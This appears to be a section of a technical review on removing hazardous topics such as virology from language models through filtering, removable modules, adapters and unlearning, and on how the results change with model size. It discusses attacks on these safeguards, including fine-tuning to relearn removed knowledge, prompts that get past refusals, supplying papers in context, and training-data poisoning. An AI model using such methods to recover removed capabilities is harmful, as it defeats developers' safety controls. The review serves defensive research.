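DEMix failed with small topics because each expert had to learn English from scratch. FlexOlmo's experts start from a trained model, but they still can't learn from each other. With four experts, the combined model averaged 47.8 over 24 tasks. A model trained on all the same data together scored 51.5, but used twice the computation. With equal computation and half the data, joint training scored only 46.3, so separating the experts lowers performance less than one might expect.

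The guarantee covers only a dataset, not everything the model knows about its topic. Shi and colleagues used a classifier to remove news articles from the public text, but any articles it missed are still in the base model's training data. The public text also contains other pages about the same events. This may be acceptable for a newspaper that wants to withdraw its archive. A developer who wants to remove virology would have to filter the public text first and would face the usual problems with labels.

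### Choosing after training

With any of these designs, a developer can wait until after training to decide which topics to remove. If a topic turns out to be more dangerous than expected, they can switch off its module the same day, without the damage that post-hoc unlearning usually does to other subjects. They can also switch the module back on later, which is impossible with a model that never trained on the topic.

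A company that keeps its weights private could run one copy of the model and switch modules on for each request depending on the user, which Roland and colleagues propose as a form of access control. A user without access to a module can't switch it on with a clever prompt, though such a prompt can get around a refusal. The user could still paste a virology paper into the prompt, and O'Brien and colleagues found that models retrained without such material use it quite well when it is supplied.

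Modules can also run at partial strength. When Roland and colleagues multiplied the virology module's output by a number that rose from 0 to 1, the model's ratio on virology climbed steadily to 0.98, while the ratio on general text stayed flat. It isn't clear who would use a module at partial strength, since nobody has tested which facts come back first as the strength increases.

A developer publishing the weights would delete the modules before release and keep the complete model for trusted customers. The public version would have to withstand fine-tuning by anyone, on any amount of text. A filtered base with adapters may be safer if the labels are nearly complete, and GRAM may be safer if they aren't.

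But the developer has to choose the topics before training. If the modules cover virology and nuclear physics, and a year later the developer wants to remove chemical weapons, there is no module for it to delete. Adding a topic later is much easier. Gururangan and colleagues trained eight new experts for a finished DEMix model and left everything else frozen. In their smallest model, average perplexity on the new kinds of text fell from 21.4 to 16.0, and the model forgot nothing. A cautious developer could therefore leave questionable subjects out of the main training run and add them as modules afterwards, but would still have to identify those subjects before training.

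Entanglement also limits what a module can separate. The vaccine laboratory that gets the virology module gets all of it, including whatever would help to make a virus more dangerous. Splitting virology into a harmless and a harmful module would require separate labels for each, and many papers would belong in both. Removing virology may also damage the model's knowledge of general biology. Roland and colleagues report only one average for all general text, most of which has nothing to do with biology, so such damage could easily go unnoticed. Shilov and colleagues measured neighbouring subjects separately and found losses there.

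Nobody has yet turned one of these GRAM or shared-pool models into a chatbot. That takes further training on conversations, and a developer would have to decide which modules to leave on during that training. If the virology module is on and the core is being trained too, the core may pick up virology from the answers. If the module is off, the model is trained to answer questions about viruses without the module that holds most of its virology, which could teach it to make things up. Applying GRAM's rules to the conversations might avoid both problems, but someone would have to label the conversations by topic too.

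## How the results change with model size

To isolate the effect of size, researchers have to repeat one experiment with models of several sizes, because separate experiments usually differ in other ways too. For example, the model retrained without biology was ten times larger than the one retrained without deadline stories, but it also learned from an encyclopaedia instead of children's stories. Four studies repeat an experiment at several sizes, with models from 8 million to 5 billion parameters.

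### Why the training text grows too

In these studies, larger models train on more text. The computation for a training run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so with a fixed amount of computation, doubling the model's size means halving the text. A model that is too large stops training too early, and one that is too small can't make good use of all its text. Hoffmann and colleagues worked out the best balance, called compute-optimal training, in 2022. Glarou and Jaggi follow their rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. Under this rule, a model ten times larger trains on ten times as much text, which takes about a hundred times the computation.

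Without this rule, the largest models in a series would be badly undertrained, and the results would be of little use for understanding large models in normal use. But the rule also means that a larger original model has been trained on more text about the removed topic. If a retrained model falls further behind the original as both grow, the cause could be the extra parameters, the extra text on the topic, or both.

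### Filtering out medicine

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on web pages without medical text. At each size, they measured the filtered model's loss on medical articles, then used a curve through the losses of their unfiltered models to estimate how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss.

An unfiltered model could predict medical articles about as well as the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with document filtering, using about 30 times less computation. For the model of the same size trained with medical tokens replaced by a placeholder, the factor was more than 7,000. Both factors were smaller for smaller models. In a compute-optimal series, computation grows with the square of model size, so the matching unfiltered models would have about 330 million and 22 million parameters, the second being about one eightieth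 the size of the model trained with token removal.

The factor grows because the medical loss of the filtered models falls more slowly with size than that of the unfiltered ones. For example, if each tenfold increase in computation lowered the unfiltered loss by 10% and the filtered loss by 5%, an unfiltered model would need only about 3.07 times as much computation to lower its loss by 5%. The factor would then be multiplied by 10/3.07, or about 3.3, with every tenfold increase in the filtered model's computation. It would keep growing for as long as the filtered loss fell more slowly.

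As models grow, filtering becomes more effective only in comparison with unfiltered models of the same size. A larger filtered model still predicts medical text better than a smaller filtered one, so the growing factor should not much reassure a developer who cares about what a model can do rather than how much ability it lost.

The figure of 7,000 is also less certain than the trend. The smallest model in the series used roughly 900 times less computation than the largest, so a factor of 7,000 is outside the range the series covers. Rathi and Radford also list settings for a 13-million-parameter model, but if its loss isn't part of the curve, they must have extended the curve below the models they trained. With the slopes in the example, even a 5% error in the loss would change the factor almost threefold.

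Size also affects how strict a filter can be. In models of up to 521 million parameters, stricter filters raised the loss on every kind of text, but with enough computation they gave a better balance between removing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge. Rathi and Radford explain that a strict filter removes nearly all the medical text but leaves some of everything else, and that large models can learn a retained subject, such as biology, from the little that is left. However, a large model might also learn a lot of medicine from the little medical text that the filter missed.

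Small models trained with token filtering were worse than unfiltered ones at telling medical tokens from others, which a model needs to do to refuse medical questions. The difference shrank as the models grew.

### Filtering, modules and adapters up to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues cover the widest range of model sizes, with seven from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The largest model took about 10,000 times as much computation as the smallest. At each size they compared filtering, adapters and GRAM, which trains a removable module for each topic. They tested only the version that keeps virology and removes cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. Each module or adapter had about 10% as many parameters as the original model's neuron blocks.

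As the models grew, the filtered ones did about as well as before on general text and virology, while their compute ratio on the removed subjects fell. GRAM and adapters gave results close to those of filtering at every size. These results are the best evidence that a single training run can replace several retrained models beyond toy scale.

The ratio after fine-tuning on the removed subjects also fell, but this is partly due to the test. Roland and colleagues used the same half a million tokens per subject at every size, while the original model's training text on each subject grew a hundredfold:

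| Parameters | General training text | Training text on each subject | Fine-tuning text, as a share of the subject's training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.96 billion tokens | 2.4 million tokens | 22% |
| 800 million | 16.1 billion | 40 million | 1.3% |
| 5 billion | 99.4 billion | 249 million | 0.2% |

An attacker who gets back a fifth of the text on a subject should recover more than one who gets back a five-hundredth, which is why Roland and colleagues expected the ratio to fall. If the attacker's supply of text grew with the model, larger models might be no harder to teach than smaller ones.

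The largest GRAM model did unexpectedly well on virology, which Roland and colleagues treat as an anomaly. In the smaller GRAM runs, they had oversampled the topics to make up for diluted gradients. At 5 billion parameters, they kept the gradients separate but still oversampled the topics. They think normal sampling would have brought the virology result close to those of filtering and adapters, but they haven't repeated the run to check.

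The original models used separate gradients at every size, but the filtered and adapter models used them only at 5 billion parameters. For the filtered and adapter models, the last step in the series therefore changes the training procedure as well as the size. In a comparison at 200 million parameters, separating the gradients raised an ordinary model's ratio on the four topics from 0.76 to 1.00, but hardly changed how much GRAM or the adapters removed. The trend for removed subjects is therefore probably sound, but the trend for the kept subject is harder to interpret.

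*Removing Topics from Small Language Models* reports only one training run per model at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, compared with three at each smaller size. The results at the two largest sizes matter most for extrapolation, but they have no estimate of chance variation.

### Leakage in small models

Shilov and colleagues tested selective gradient masking (SGTM) over a much narrower range of sizes, from 8 million to 64 million parameters. They found that leakage, the share of the unmarked Spanish that in effect trained the remaining parameters, fell with each increase in size, regardless of how much of the Spanish was unmarked.

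Models of every size had the same number of reserved neurons and attention heads per layer, so the reserved share of the network shrank as the models grew. This makes the result more encouraging, since the larger unreserved part might have been expected to learn more Spanish. But the larger models also trained on more marked Spanish, which may have helped the reserved parameters specialise, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

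Leakage is a proportion, and the amount of unmarked training text grows with model size. A compute-optimal model a thousand times larger than the 64-million-parameter one would train on a thousand times as much unmarked Spanish, so its leakage would have to be a thousand times lower for it to learn no more Spanish. An eightfold range of model sizes is far too narrow to show whether leakage would fall that quickly.

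### Relearning in larger models

Rathi and Radford measured how much fine-tuning models needed to regain the lost medical performance, as a share of the original training computation. Larger models needed a smaller share, whichever method had removed the performance. The share fell fastest with size for models edited with RMU, which scrambles activations on text about the topic being removed. The gap between editing and filtering therefore widened with size.

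This fits the idea that an edit leaves knowledge behind, since a larger original model has more to leave. But the RMU settings could also explain some of the decline. Rathi and Radford used the same learning rate, target strength and number of steps for every model, and always edited three layers, out of 7 in the 61-million-parameter model and 32 in the largest. They would need to tune RMU separately at each size to find out how much of the decline is unavoidable.

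Glarou and Jaggi found no such decline. Their RMU models needed 1.34 times as much text as models trained with filtering alone at the smallest size, and 1.47 times as much at the largest. The two results are compatible because Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to models trained on filtered text.

The number of tokens needed to undo filtering alone was nearly the same at every model size, but as the models grew, it fell about twelvefold as a share of the training text. Only DETER, which adds gradient ascent to filtering, took clearly more tokens to undo in larger models.

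### Why the gap might widen

Roland and colleagues say that small models have high compute ratios because they learn mostly general English, and this might also explain why the gap widens. For example, a small model trained on virology papers might learn from sentences like "The virus stays latent in the ganglia" that "in" often precedes "the", which it could have learned just as well from recipes. A larger model has already learned such patterns and can go on to learn that a latent herpes virus stays in the ganglia, which requires text about viruses.

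As a hypothetical example, a small original model might have a loss of 4.0 on virology papers and its filtered counterpart 4.1, while a large original model might have a loss of 2.5 and its filtered counterpart 2.9. Filtering raises the small model's loss only slightly because the original had hardly learned any virology.

Roland and colleagues offer this as speculation. One could test it by sorting the words of virology papers into general and technical ones and tracking the loss on each group as the models grow. If they are right, nearly all the widening should come from the technical words. Training a large and a small model on the same amount of virology would also show whether the extra text matters more than the extra parameters.

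Larger models may also become better at working out a removed topic from the remaining text, which would narrow the gap. In models with up to 5 billion parameters, any such effect has been smaller than what the original models gained from reading about the topic. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few texts a filter misses or from examples that a search tool adds to the prompt.

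### How far the trends can be extended

Meta's Llama 3 405B has 81 times as many parameters as the largest model in any of these series. Predicting its behaviour would mean extending the trend by almost the full range that Roland and colleagues tested. The series also include only models trained on the compute-optimal amount of data, usually taken to be about 20 tokens per parameter. O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered out text related to biological weapons, trained on about 80. Nobody has measured how training a model of fixed size for longer affects the gap.

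The trends also concern loss, which doesn't always change in step with ability. A model could have a somewhat lower loss on virology papers and still be unable to plan an experiment, or it could gain a useful ability with only a small change in average loss. Rathi and Radford could use exam questions only at their largest model size, so they have just one result for medical ability, which agrees with the trend in loss.

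Medicine and Spanish are stand-ins for dangerous subjects, which are probably rarer and harder to label. Shilov and colleagues add that they used a simple transformer, whereas many modern models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their parameters. Gradient routing might work differently in those models.

Labelling could also get harder. Rathi and Radford took their labels from models far more capable than the ones they were training, but the developer of the most capable model has no better model to take labels from. They tested a small version of this problem by training a classifier based on a 224-million-parameter model on labels from one based on a 13-million-parameter model. The larger classifier became more accurate than the smaller one at labelling tokens, but less accurate at labelling documents. A developer may not need a more capable model to label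 text, though, because recognising that a passage is about virology probably takes less skill than understanding it.

The most serious doubt is about the text that filters miss. Shilov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful documents in the training text. It found that the number of documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same is true of the documents a filter misses, filters must become more accurate as models and their training sets grow. In the series by Roland and colleagues, a filter that missed 1% of the virology would let through 24,000 tokens at 50 million parameters and about 2.5 million at 5 billion. It would have to catch 99.99% of the virology to let through only 24,000 tokens at the larger size.

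But attackers write poisoned documents to have as much influence as possible, and changing one behaviour takes less data than teaching a subject. The medical series is more direct evidence. If its document filter missed the same share of medical text at every size, it let through roughly 30 times as much at the largest size as at the smallest, yet the filtered models still fell further behind the unfiltered ones as size increased. The amount of text needed to learn medicine is therefore unlikely to be fixed across these sizes. The evidence is weaker for a short recipe or a single dangerous fact, which a large model might learn from a handful of documents.

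### Which findings have been tested in larger models

Some findings have support from models with billions of parameters, while others still rest on much smaller ones. The sizes below are the largest at which researchers also trained a model on filtered text for comparison:

| Finding | Largest size | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Edited models relearn a topic faster than retrained ones | 6.9 billion | One size and one learning rate; the series across sizes stops at 1.8 billion |
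| Retrained models fall further behind the original as size grows | 5 billion | Loss only, and single runs from 2 billion |
| GRAM and adapters match filtering when all labels are present | 5 billion | The same, plus a change in training procedure at 5 billion |
| Gradient routing removes more than filtering when many labels are missing | 400 million | No series across sizes for real subjects |
| A student that copies a retrained model's outputs still relearns quickly if it starts from the original's weights | 300 million | Only Korean and arithmetic |
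| UNDO can match retraining | 300 million | The test at 2 billion had no retrained model |
| Leakage falls with size | 64 million | Only Spanish stories |

Missing labels are the main reason to choose GRAM over filtering or adapters, so repeating the test with half the labels at several model sizes would be especially useful. It would also show whether the very small modules GRAM needed at 400 million parameters suit a model ten times larger.
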